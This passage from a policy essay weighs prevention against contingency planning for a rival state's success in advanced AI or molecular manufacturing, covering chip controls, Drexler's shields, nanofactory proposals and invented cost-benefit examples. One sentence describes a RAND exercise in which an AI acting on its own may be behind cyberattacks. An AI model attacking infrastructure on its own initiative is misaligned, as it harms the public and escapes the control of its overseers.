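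Early evidence of its effect is thin. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published in The Business Times that month, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. This is a worst-case forecast, and Moonshot would benefit if Washington thought the rule too harsh or if investors blamed the rule for delays. Still, a loss of access would plausibly slow its releases.

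Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases would matter if it halved the company's rate of progress. A developer that started eight months behind would then be 14 months behind after a year and 20 after two. If Moonshot used the extra time to make each release a bigger improvement, it would fall behind more slowly.

How much a chip shortage holds back a rival depends on how much progress comes from computing power rather than better algorithms. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. By the calculation used earlier for verification, that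 would take at most about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days. A large Chinese company could probably assemble that many, or the equivalent in weaker chips, even under tight controls.

Better algorithms also reduce an advantage in chips. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a country limited to a tenth of its rival's computing power could train an equally good model about 15 months later, if it learned of new methods as they appeared. A country with half the computing power would need less than five months. The rival would have better models by then, so the controls could preserve a gap, but they would only delay the follower in reaching any given level of ability.

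Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better methods. A country short of chips can run fewer experiments, so it makes fewer discoveries of its own and depends more on those of others. Chip controls therefore work better when the leader also keeps its methods secret and stops rivals from training on its models' answers. If the methods leak, the follower gets the results of experiments it lacked the chips to run.

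Chips also limit what a country can do with a model it already has. If countries A and B have equally capable AI models that can do research, but B has a tenth of the chips, B can run only about a tenth as many copies. When AI does most of the work of improving AI, that gap could matter more than when B trained its first such model. Chip controls are therefore more useful for slowing a rival's research and limiting its use of AI than for preventing it from getting a particular system.

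Kaplan's account casts doubt on judging a rival by its computing power. He also wrote that public estimates of how much computing Anthropic used to train its models have typically been too high. If outsiders misjudge an American company that publishes a lot about its work, their estimates of a secret project abroad will probably be even less accurate, whether they want to deter it, sabotage it or decide how tightly to restrict its chips.

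Denial, like the raid on Osirak, also changes what the rival wants. Chinese leaders were seeking independence from foreign chips before the latest rule, and the rule gives them another reason to pay for it. Huawei's chips are still behind, so independence will take years. If China achieves it, the United States will lose its power to cut off the supply and much of its knowledge of how many chips China has.

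Until then, tighter controls put China in the position of the declining state. If its leaders believe that superintelligence is near and that the controls will keep them from getting it, they will have a motive to act before the gap grows, by stealing models, sabotaging American projects or threatening Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. A war would still be ruinous for China, and nothing in its public behaviour suggests that it is planning one for this reason.

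## What would planning for a rival's success involve?

Agreements can fail, and neither chip controls nor bombs reliably stop a determined rival, so a state may want preparations that limit the harm if the rival succeeds. Writers on nanotechnology worked out detailed plans for a world with assemblers, but most of these plans would not help a state whose rival got there first, because only whoever built the first assembler could carry them out.

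### Sealed laboratories and limited assemblers

In 1986 Drexler expected that people would be able to build dangerous replicators before they could build defences against them. He proposed two kinds of machine that would let people use the technology in the meantime.

Limited assemblers would give the public cheap houses, computers and medical devices. Each would make only the products its designers had programmed, and would copy itself a fixed number of times or not at all. Engineers could make it depend on a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory, and give it spare copies of its instructions so that it would repair mutations instead of evolving. With these products available, other groups would have less reason to steal assemblers or develop their own.

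Scientists would need more freedom, so Drexler imagined a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb that plugs into a computer. Millions of assemblers work at its centre, in a space no wider than a human hair. The user moves a simulated arm on the screen, and a real arm copies the movements. Sensors, a diamond shell and an incendiary charge surround the workspace, and the charge destroys everything inside if anyone breaks in. Only information can leave the laboratory. Once the public had reviewed a design for safety, limited assemblers could make it for everyone.

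But both machines guard against accidents and hobbyists much better than against states. Drexler expected people to test even "voracious replicators" in these laboratories. They couldn't take a replicator out, but they could leave with a tested design. A rival state would want that information, and with unrestricted assemblers it could build the replicator. The locks on limited assemblers have a similar weakness. Drexler said nobody could reprogramme these assemblers without special tools that only assemblers can make, but a rival with its own assemblers could make the tools.

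Drexler relied on redundancy to make the seals trustworthy. He compared them to a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. He estimated that the bridge would last about ten years with six cables and more than ten million years with ten. According to a note in the web edition, a reader found a problem with the arithmetic. The benefit depends on the cables failing independently, which isn't true of laboratories built to one design, because a thief who learns to open one can open them all. Drexler proposed using several independent designs, which helps only if no thief can study them all.

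### Active shields

Drexler's proposed long-term defence was the active shield, a population of tiny machines that would hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt bacteria. To develop these shields, engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would compete inside sealed laboratories, some designing attackers and others defenders. The best shields would then go through trials in Earth-like environments in space.

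He thought defence could win because it often does in nature. Cells still fight off viruses after a billion years of competition, and a defender has local knowledge, stockpiles and prepared positions. He admitted that defences had often failed too. Failure matters more for a shield than it does in biology. When an immune system fails, one animal dies and the species survives, but a failed shield might leave no survivors to improve it.

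The shield also depends on winning the race. Drexler found it hard to predict how an open-ended arms race between powers with assemblers would end. He was confident in shields because he expected the leading force to have already stopped every other state. If a rival got assemblers first, a country's shield designs wouldn't protect it until it caught up, though they would still be worth having because it could then start building immediately.

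One version of the idea doesn't need assemblers. Drexler described satellites that would shoot down missiles only when they detected a massive launch, whoever had ordered it. Foreign inspectors could examine the key parts and learn what the system did without learning how to make it. Such a shield would protect a country that was behind as well as one that was ahead. But its neutrality could help an aggressor. If a state disarmed its rival mostly by sabotage, the shield would shoot down the victim's retaliatory missiles.

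In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson (who had helped Drexler write *Unbounding the Future*), Miller and Duettmann tried to remove the leading force from the plan. They wanted many parties to design the shield openly and release it simultaneously. Its machines would monitor one another and everybody else, act at once against any machine that broke the rules, and show people what they saw only if it met criteria agreed beforehand. William Binney, an official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), had tried something similar with ThinThread, a surveillance programme that kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The NSA cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001.

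This version is fairer, but a state that finished its part early would have to wait for the others. The shield would also need computers that nobody can hack. Peterson and colleagues say engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but hardly anyone uses them because so much existing software would need rebuilding. They think even a major breach wouldn't change this, because governments would respond by spending more on the familiar methods that had just failed.

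### One factory for the whole world

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology proposed an international project to develop a restricted nanofactory and share it with the world, a plan Vandermolen later built on. In his 2003 article in the Kurzweil Library, Phoenix described a machine that would turn a design file into a finished product within hours. Designers would combine tested units called "nanoblocks", each just large enough to hold a motor or a computer, instead of placing individual atoms. The project could give away the means to make water filters and mosquito nets, and let companies profit from other goods. Phoenix thought the project might also support arms control, if states could be kept from developing the technology on their own.

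The plan is vulnerable to a single break-in, because one nanofactory can make another. If someone defeated the controls on one machine and each factory could copy itself in twelve hours, there would be more than 16,000 unrestricted factories after a week. Phoenix expected people to try, especially where governments or patent holders kept the price high.

In *Revolution in a Box* (Cascio, 2006), the Center said that even a planet-wide dictator with total control of the technology would not make it safe. It thought a thousand people or groups with access would already be a substantial danger, and was not certain that a million would be much worse. That seems optimistic. If each holder has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the yearly risk is about 10 percent with a thousand holders, and disaster is almost certain with a million. The Center argued that open access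 would let more people design defences, but those defences would have to make each holder about a thousand times less dangerous to keep the total risk the same as with a thousand holders.

A worldwide body might also come too late. Treder, in *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of MNT*, said that setting one up might take twenty years, while Phoenix thought the technology could arrive in ten. Treder (2006) later warned that last-minute policy could worsen the problems it was meant to solve. Phoenix also expected a country with its own established programme to be less willing to join.

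Like Vandermolen's version, the Center's project is a plan to win the race on everyone's behalf. If a rival won, an international body that already existed might still be useful, since it could negotiate with the winner for everyone else, but the factories would come too late.

### What Drexler thinks now

Drexler now studies the geopolitics of advanced AI at RAND Europe, according to *About the Author* on his website. He still wants people to design defences before they have the tools to build them. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (Drexler, 2024), he accepts that governments will keep competing for now, but wants them to have plans ready for a late "pivot" to shared defence.

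Researchers would first study defensive systems and discuss them unofficially with experts from rival countries. As AI made the outcome of the competition harder to predict, governments might adopt the resulting plans. AI would then help design and mass-produce the defences while each side checked what the other was building. Drexler thinks the change could take years, or conceivably months. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he adds that planners could prepare for it without their leaders' endorsement.

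In 1986 he wanted the democracies to keep a comfortable lead. He now thinks nobody can be confident of winning, because a government can't know how fast AI will improve, what its rivals are hiding, or how a war between two AI-equipped forces would go. If it did become confident, its rival might attack first. He has also become more hopeful about verification through what he calls structured transparency, in which each side learns only a few agreed facts. Software might remove secrets from documents, for example, or limit how many questions an inspector can ask. He now mentions molecular manufacturing only in a footnote, where he calls it realistic but outside what people currently find credible.

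Many people would object that AI might make attacking easier than defending. Drexler replies that this comparison usually assumes similar numbers on both sides. A hundred interceptors for every missile might protect a country even if each interceptor cost more than the missile. But a rival that was free to build would add missiles too, so the defender's advantage in numbers has to come from a verified agreement. His pivot is therefore mostly a way of reaching agreement late in a race, and it would do little for a country whose rival had already won.

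*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) illustrates the choice with invented payoffs. If both states pursue defence, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, either could win or lose 100. Drexler writes that informed states with confidence in each other would cooperate. But if the last case is an even gamble, worth zero on average, each state does better by seeking domination whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, though a state gains only 5 by seeking domination when its rival pursues defence.

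Even poor inspections could remove that temptation. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability d, and both states then race, cheating a cooperative rival is worth 100(1 − d), which is less than 95 once d is above 5 percent. Fear of being cheated is harder to remove. Before a state cooperates, it needs to believe that its rival will cooperate with a probability of at least (1 − d)/0.95. That is 53 percent if inspectors catch half of all cheats and 11 percent if they catch nine in ten.

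Drexler rates cooperation almost as highly as victory because he expects AI to make everyone far richer. Suppose the world's output grows a thousandfold, and each doubling of a country's wealth is worth the same to it. A country that ends up with 90 percent of the total instead of half then benefits only about 9 percent more. Drexler admits that his figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary", and his argument won't persuade a government that wants power over its rival more than wealth.

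Drexler is much vaguer about the defences themselves. In a forum discussion of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one reader complained that his introduction to the subject was mostly big metaphors that explained no mechanism. The complaint also fits the 2025 essay's claim that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". Positioning them is the difficult part. His example, AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere to stop an engineered pandemic, would require access to a rival's laboratories as well as one's own. He acknowledges that such a system could become dystopian.

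### Watching for a rival's progress

To prepare for a rival's success in AI, a government first needs some chance of noticing it. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its duties include assessing any pursuit of artificial general intelligence by America's adversaries and developing "counter-artificial intelligence strategies". It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with a public version, and its mandate ends in December 2027. Senator Mike Rounds's earlier bill (U.S. Senate, 2025) called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

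Warning about rivals is only part of the committee's job. Two of its six duties concern adversaries, while three concern how the Pentagon should adopt advanced AI. The law requires it to meet at least once every three months, so half of a six-month American lead could pass between meetings. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would add a team to monitor China's progress continuously. Such a team would suit the problem better, though it would still struggle to detect a model that a Chinese company kept to itself.

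### Defences that work without a lead

Early warning is of little use to a country that can't act on it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people underrate what a country without the leading AI could do. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he criticised a well-known scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if AI speeds up technology in general, countries without the best model should also get better at stopping diseases and cyberattacks. That would take time, so his argument is stronger if progress is slow.

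Some measures that sound like defences are really attempts to stop a rival from succeeding. Lawfare reports that Section 6601 of the same defence act directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by rival states. Preventing theft makes a rival's success less likely, but it would not protect the public if the rival succeeded anyway. Stronger power grids, safer software and vaccine stockpiles would still help in that case. An October 2026 article in AI Frontiers proposed federal seed money for start-ups working on such resilience.

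Former American officials have argued that the best defence is to stay ahead. The NonZero Newsletter quotes Chris McGuire, who served in the Biden administration, as saying that allied cybersecurity depends on "maximizing the US lead over China in AI". A lead does help, because the country with the better model can find the flaws in its own software first, but it must also repair them before its rival finds them. If it uses a six-month lead to build attack tools instead, its hospitals and power stations remain as exposed as before. Repairs would continue to protect against those flaws even if the rival later took the lead.

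### Keeping the country running

Peterson and colleagues consider the American electricity grid the most urgent weakness. They cite an estimate by the insurance market Lloyd's that a cyberattack on it could cost up to $1 trillion, and warn that several states could lose power for months. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, called for a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI threats. That would help them react to an attack, but they also need ways to keep working during one, such as water pumps that staff can run by hand.

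Continuity of government means keeping lawful leaders in charge when communications fail or officials die. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of national continuity policy, though not because of AI. The same order moved more responsibility for preparedness to states and local governments. That makes sense for floods, but less sense for an attack by a rival's AI, which could hit every state at once.

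Fear can do as much harm as an attack itself. In one of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's scenarios, published by Nanowerk (2007), attackers use hundreds of tiny drones to spread influenza in four American cities. Doctors identify the virus quickly and only a few thousand people die, but millions try to flee. A continuity plan therefore has to cover what leaders will tell the public in the first hours, and how they would prove a message came from them if AI could imitate their voices.

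### The day a rival announces success

Governments also need to be able to talk to each other in a crisis. The main AI example is the incident channel between the United States and China, though it is for reporting accidents rather than for handling one side's claim to have won the race.

Leaders who hear such a claim would have to decide quickly whether to believe it, whether to put forces on alert and whether to offer a deal. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles show why they shouldn't simply accept it. They could decide in advance what evidence they would want, such as a test on problems of their own choosing, and who would examine it. They could also rule out some reactions. Dispersing missiles might be wise if a rival really could find them all, but after a false claim it could start the crisis everyone feared. A Nanowerk introduction to another of the Center's scenarios makes the general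 point that a response that looks robust in one future may be dangerous in another, so planners should look for responses that work in several.

Exercises are an inexpensive way to test possible responses. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop games while preparing its scenario. *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants play senior American officials during cyberattacks involving AI. The players don't know at first whether a foreign government, a terrorist group or an AI acting on its own is responsible, and the right response depends on which it is. Games like these can't predict what real leaders would do, but they can reveal that nobody has the authority to make a decision, or that two agencies expect each other to make it.

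*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, imagines a clash between American and Chinese general AI in 2030 and argues that conventional military frameworks can't manage such a weapon. If that's right, adding AI to existing war plans won't be enough. But plans for checking a claim, restoring power and phoning the other side would be useful however strange the weapon was.

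### Could preparing make things worse?

Some preparations look like preparations to attack. Gubrud feared that shelters would, and missile defences raise the same problem. In a discussion of *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, one participant summarises Drexler as replying that defensive and offensive build-ups have usually been hard to tell apart, but that better verification could help. Until it does, a state can begin with measures that would hardly help it to strike first and would not alarm others much, such as spare transformers and vaccines. Publishing plans also helps, so the public version of the steering committee's report could reassure China. But the law also allows a classified annex, and Chinese analysts may assume that the "counter-artificial intelligence strategies" in it include sabotage.

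A second objection is that people who expect to survive a rival's success will try less hard to prevent the race. Drexler's willingness to let the competition continue until late partly supports this objection. But preparation can also make restraint easier, since a state that can survive being cheated needs less trust in its rival. This works only if the defences help a restrained state more than a racing one. If they make racing against a racing rival safer by the same amount, the trust needed in the earlier stag hunt stays at two-thirds. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state still does better by racing even if it can survive being cheated.

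Preparations also cost money, and the technology may never arrive. If governments had taken Treder's advice in 2003 and spent twenty years building an international administration, there would have been no nanofactories for it to administer in 2023. The loss would have been modest if most of the work was research and planning, but much larger if they had built defences specific to nanotechnology. General defences are a safer investment. Peterson and colleagues point out that a world protected against attacks with advanced nanotechnology would also be protected against biological ones, so work on biological defences is useful even if assemblers are never built.

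Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people can't always leave these problems to future AI systems. Some decisions will come before AI is good enough to help, and a committee has to exist before it can use AI's advice. Drexler expects AI to do most of the engineering, but he also wants people to work out the plans first. At this stage that mostly means paying for analysts, exercises and meetings, which cost very little compared with the technology itself.

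## When is prevention better than contingency planning?

Exercises and planning papers are cheap enough to need little justification. Spare transformers, missile defences and teams of inspectors cost much more, and they compete for the same money and attention. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) gave economists a simple way to compare such measures. It distinguishes self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. For a company worried about hackers, *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) counts firewalls and staff training as self-protection, and backups and recovery plans as self-insurance.

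For a state worried about a rival, self-protection is prevention and self-insurance is contingency planning. A household can also buy a policy from an insurer, but Ihori and McGuire point out in *National Adversity* (2008) that a whole country usually can't.

### Thirty percent of a hundred

The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. A government that wants to keep its total burden low should minimise

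probability × damage + cost of prevention + cost of preparation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 30 percent chance of getting a dangerous technology first and doing 100 units of damage with it. The expected loss is 30. An agreement that halves the probability reduces that loss by 15, and preparations that cut the damage by 40 percent reduce it by 12. Doing both leaves an expected loss of 0.15 × 60, or 9. That is a reduction of 21, less than the two separate reductions added together (27).

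Adding 15 and 12 counts some of the harm twice. Preparations help only if the rival does harm, and the agreement halves the chance of that, so it reduces the value of preparations from 12 to 6. Preparations also leave less damage for the agreement to prevent, which reduces its value from 15 to 9. If prevention removes a fraction *a* of the probability of harm and preparation removes a fraction *b* of the damage, together they remove *a* + *b* − *ab* of the expected loss.

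Both may still be worth buying, depending on the price:

| | Expected loss | Total if each measure costs 5 | Total if each measure costs 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Prevention only | 15 | 20 | 23 |
| Preparation only | 18 | 23 | 26 |
| Both | 9 | 19 | 25 |

The government should buy both prevention and preparation if they cost 5 each, but only prevention if they cost 8 each, even though preparation would be worth 8 if prevention weren't available.

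Chong adds that the costs can also interact. Prevention and recovery may compete for the same staff, which makes each more expensive, or they may share set-up costs. For example, good intelligence about a rival helps inspectors check an agreement and gives civil defence more warning. If sharing saved 3 of the combined cost of 16, doing both would bring the total to 22, making it a better choice than prevention alone.

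Preventing a technology also means losing whatever good it would have done. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* notes that a ban on deepwater drilling would remove one source of catastrophe but would often be undesirable. A ban on assemblers would mean giving up medicines and cheap goods, while a contingency plan such as stockpiling vaccines costs only money.

Expected loss is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do, so halving either one reduces the loss equally. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg apply this reasoning to extinction risk. They multiply the chance that a catastrophe starts, the chance that it then becomes global, and the chance that it then kills everyone, and they recommend working on whichever is easiest to halve.

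Money is usually poorly spent on a stage that a disaster is almost certain to get past. For instance, if a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, it will almost certainly be global, so money should go to deflecting asteroids and feeding survivors rather than to containing the damage. Because the easiest improvements at each stage come first, a large budget should be spread across every stage where progress is possible, but a small one may do the most good at a single stage.

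### Changing one condition at a time

If no preparation can reduce the damage, only prevention is worthwhile. Without useful preparations, the value of prevention in the example goes back up from 9 to 15. Bill Joy's case for relinquishment depends on this condition. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* records the same argument, that people should block assembler research because someone might use the results to cause extraordinary damage. It is plausible that no preparation would help against replicators that eat the biosphere, but less plausible for a rival that wants to rule other countries, since working hospitals and water supplies would still save lives.

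In the opposite case, nothing can prevent the danger from arriving. In *The Big One*, a review of the American judge Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004), Parson (2007) points out that if nothing available can make a catastrophe less likely, the right amount to spend on avoiding it is zero, however terrible it would be. Preparation then keeps its full value of 12, or 40 if the rival is certain to succeed.

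Even if somebody is bound to build a technology, governments may still be able to influence who builds it first, how carefully, and whether several states race to do so.

If the technology is unlikely to be feasible at all, it may be too early to buy either prevention or preparation. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it can work, and the 30 percent applies only if it can. The expected loss falls to 3. Prevention would then save 1.5 and preparation 1.2, so at a price of 5 neither is worth buying today.

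If the government can wait to learn whether the technology works, however, it pays for the measures only in the one case in ten where the answer is yes. Buying both measures in that case cuts its total burden from 30 to 19. A one-in-ten chance of saving 11 makes the option to decide later worth up to 1.1 now. This favours cheap contingency planning, research into feasibility and monitoring of rivals, and counts against a ban that gives up useful chemistry immediately.

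Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, similarly recommends that regulators buy an "option" to prevent harms later if those harms are irreversible and poorly understood. A register of AI chips would be such an option. It would limit nothing today, but a later agreement on computing would need it. Such an option is of little use if the warning comes too late to act on it.

A low probability is therefore a reason to choose cheaper measures, but not to ignore the danger. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006) uses the Indian Ocean tsunami as an example. A wave that kills 250,000 people once a century kills 2,500 a year on average, which easily justifies sirens and public education. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would probably cost more than it was worth.

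According to Parson, Posner quickly set aside both self-copying nanomachines and superintelligent machines in *Catastrophe*, because they would need decades of scientific advance to become real threats. Twenty-two years later, that judgment still looks reasonable for nanomachines but much less so for AI.

The last condition is whether the prevention policy frightens the rival. Suppose chip controls would halve the probability from 30 to 15 percent if the rival did nothing. If the rival instead speeds up its own programme and the probability falls only to 24 percent, the controls reduce the expected loss by 6 rather than 15. If the rival's reaction raises the probability to 36 percent, the controls increase the expected loss by 6.

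Fear can also raise the damage, because a state that expects an attack may use a new weapon sooner and on a larger scale. A policy that halves the probability but doubles the damage leaves the expected loss at 30, so the money spent on it is wasted. This condition favours contingency planning over denial or force, as long as the preparations don't look like preparations for war. It counts much less against prevention by agreement, which can reduce the rival's fear.

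### A rival that reacts

A human opponent, unlike an asteroid, adapts to preventive measures. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Fortifying American embassies reduced attacks on them, but assassinations of officials elsewhere rose.

Suppose attacks on a state's power grid and water supply would do equal damage, and the state's preparations cut the damage from a grid attack by 40 percent but do nothing for the water supply. A rival that wants to do as much harm as possible attacks the water supply, and the preparations don't reduce the harm. The state has to strengthen its weakest points together, or choose measures that help whatever the target is, such as emergency food and reliable communications.

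A rival's reaction can also help the defender, because good preparations may make an attack less rewarding and therefore less likely. Suppose the probability of an attack falls from 30 to 20 percent as the damage falls from 100 to 60. The expected loss then falls from 30 to 12, a reduction of 18. If the probability had stayed at 30 percent, the reduction would have been 12. Preparations can thus help prevent an attack without a treaty or a military strike, but only if the rival notices them, so keeping them secret would remove this benefit.

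### Deadlines and permanent losses

An agreement to stop the rival from succeeding must come before it succeeds, while some preparations can still be made afterwards. A government that can't do everything at once should therefore often start with prevention, even when the simple calculation slightly favours preparation, provided that the preparations can wait.

Vandermolen thought that controls on molecular manufacturing had to be ready before the technology arrived, because the threats would probably develop faster than any bureaucracy could respond. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of *Catastrophe*, Posner took some comfort that the greatest dangers lay decades ahead. He wrote that this left time to prepare, "but we must begin".

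The simple sum also treats a 30 percent chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 30. A country might recover from losing 30 but never from losing 100, so most governments would accept a certain loss of more than 30 to avoid the gamble. Protection against permanent losses also has to last, because small yearly risks accumulate. If the chance of such a loss is only 1 percent a year, the chance that it happens within a century is about 63 percent.

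When catastrophe is possible, Sunstein argues for taking special precautions against the worst case. That generally favours prevention, since there is no second chance to avoid extinction. But prevention can be irreversible too. A government that starts a war to stop a programme can't undo the war if the programme turns out not to exist, whereas it can lift a moratorium if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

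### How governments get the balance wrong

A government may choose badly because of the way it measures risk. Suppose its officials ignore any loss with a probability below 20 percent. If an agreement cuts the probability of losing 100 from 30 to 15 percent, they see no reason to prepare for the loss, although a 15 percent chance of it remains. Chong shows that under this kind of rule, known in finance as Value-at-Risk, the best strategy never requires both prevention and contingency planning.

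He compares it with a rule that averages the worst 20 percent of cases. Under this rule, the average loss is 100 with neither measure, 75 with prevention, 60 with preparation and 45 with both. Preparation looks better than prevention because the first part of the reduction in probability, from 30 to 20 percent, does not change the average loss in the worst fifth of cases. A cautious government may therefore reasonably prefer to prepare even when the expected loss favours prevention.

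Separate agencies can also distort the balance between prevention and contingency planning. Ihori and McGuire imagine an island that can build dikes to make floods rarer, or store food to make them less harmful. Dikes also make the food store easier to fill, because they lengthen the dry spells between floods. Without dikes, the island floods every other year, so it has to save a flood year's whole supply in one dry year. With six-foot dikes, it floods every six years, so it can save a fifth of the supply in each of five dry years.

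Suppose one agency stores so much food that people are as well off in a flood year as in a dry one. A separate dike agency then sees no benefit from preventing floods and stops building. It overlooks what preventing floods would save on food. Ihori and McGuire conclude that governments tend to spend too much on preparation and too little on prevention, and that without coordination they may spend nothing on prevention.

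That extreme result requires preparations that make up for the whole loss, and nothing could do that after a war with assemblers. It is easy to imagine a milder version, in which a ministry that has built missile defences sees less need for a treaty, and nobody there has the job of estimating how much a treaty would save on interceptors.

### Measures that pay either way

Some preparations are useful even if the rival never succeeds. Suppose those in the example mostly strengthen the power grid, and would prevent 4 in losses from storms and ordinary blackouts. The net cost of using them to protect against the rival is then only 1. Even if the technology has just a 10 percent chance of being feasible, that protection has an expected value of 1.2, so the government should buy them now.

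Spending of this kind also makes it easier to deal with several dangers at once. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when a society faces many possible catastrophes. Averting any one of them may be worth the cost, yet averting all of them may not be, because the total cost would leave people much poorer. A society that builds a grid able to survive storms, sabotage and an AI-assisted cyberattack pays once for protection against all three.

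Prevention can have such benefits too. Inspectors who learn to check one kind of data centre agreement will be better prepared to check the next, and regular talks between rivals may calm a crisis over something else. These gains are harder to estimate than the cost of a blackout.

### How much weight can the numbers bear?

Nobody can measure the probability that a rival will build assemblers or superintelligence first. Writing about disasters in general, Posner (2011) argued in *The Japanese Catastrophe* that people will work hard to avert one they think is likely, but that the right response to one they think very unlikely is hard to determine and hard to carry out politically.

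In *Catastrophe*, he answered by working backwards from what governments already spend, a method he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. Dividing annual spending on a danger by the loss it would cause gives the yearly probability at which that spending would make sense. For an asteroid two kilometres across, this came to about one in 800 million. The estimated chance of such a strike was about one in 250,000, so he concluded that governments were spending too little.

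The same method can be applied to the risk of a rival's success. A government that spends $10 million a year preparing for a loss of $100 trillion is acting as if the chance of that loss were one in ten million a year. Officials who think the chance is much higher should spend more or explain why more money wouldn't help.

Parson's main objection is that the method leaves out how much good the money does. He also showed how easily such calculations can give the opposite answer. Posner had estimated that a particle collider with a tiny chance of destroying the Earth would do $100 million more harm than good. With a different published limit on that chance, the estimated cost of the risk would have fallen from $500 million to $10 million, and the collider would have been well worth building.

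The example in this section is just as sensitive to its assumptions. When each measure costs 5, doing both has a total cost of 19, compared with 20 for prevention alone. If preparations cut the damage by 30 percent instead of 40, doing both costs 20.5 and prevention alone is better. The calculation can't settle an argument that close, but it does show that people need to argue about how much preparations would reduce the damage.

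### What each position takes for granted

Most of the main positions on nanotechnology and AI make sense if one grants their assumptions about these conditions.

| Position | What it assumes | What it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joy's relinquishment | Preparation can't limit the damage, and people can stop the research | Prevention by restraint |
| Doing nothing, an option Vandermolen rejected | The technology may prove too hard, or arrive slowly enough for people to adapt | Waiting |
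| Drexler's leading force (1986) | Nobody can stop the technology, and defences need time | Winning the race, then building shields |
| Gubrud's ban on mass production | A standoff would be too unstable to manage, but inspectors could see a build-up | Prevention by agreement |
| Threatened sabotage of AI projects | Threats deter a rival more than they frighten it into hurrying | Prevention by force |
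| Katzke and Futerman's shared restraint | Racing frightens the rival, and even the winner may lose control | Prevention by agreement |
| Buterin's defences | A country without the best AI can still limit the damage | Contingency planning |

Supporters of sabotage and supporters of shared restraint agree that a rival's superintelligence would be terrible and that it can be prevented. They disagree mainly about how a frightened rival behaves, which the simple sum does not include. Joy and Drexler agreed that assemblers would be extremely dangerous, but disagreed about whether anyone could stop them.

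Drexler no longer holds the position in the table. He still expects the technology to come but doubts anyone can be confident of winning, so he favours defences that rivals build together.
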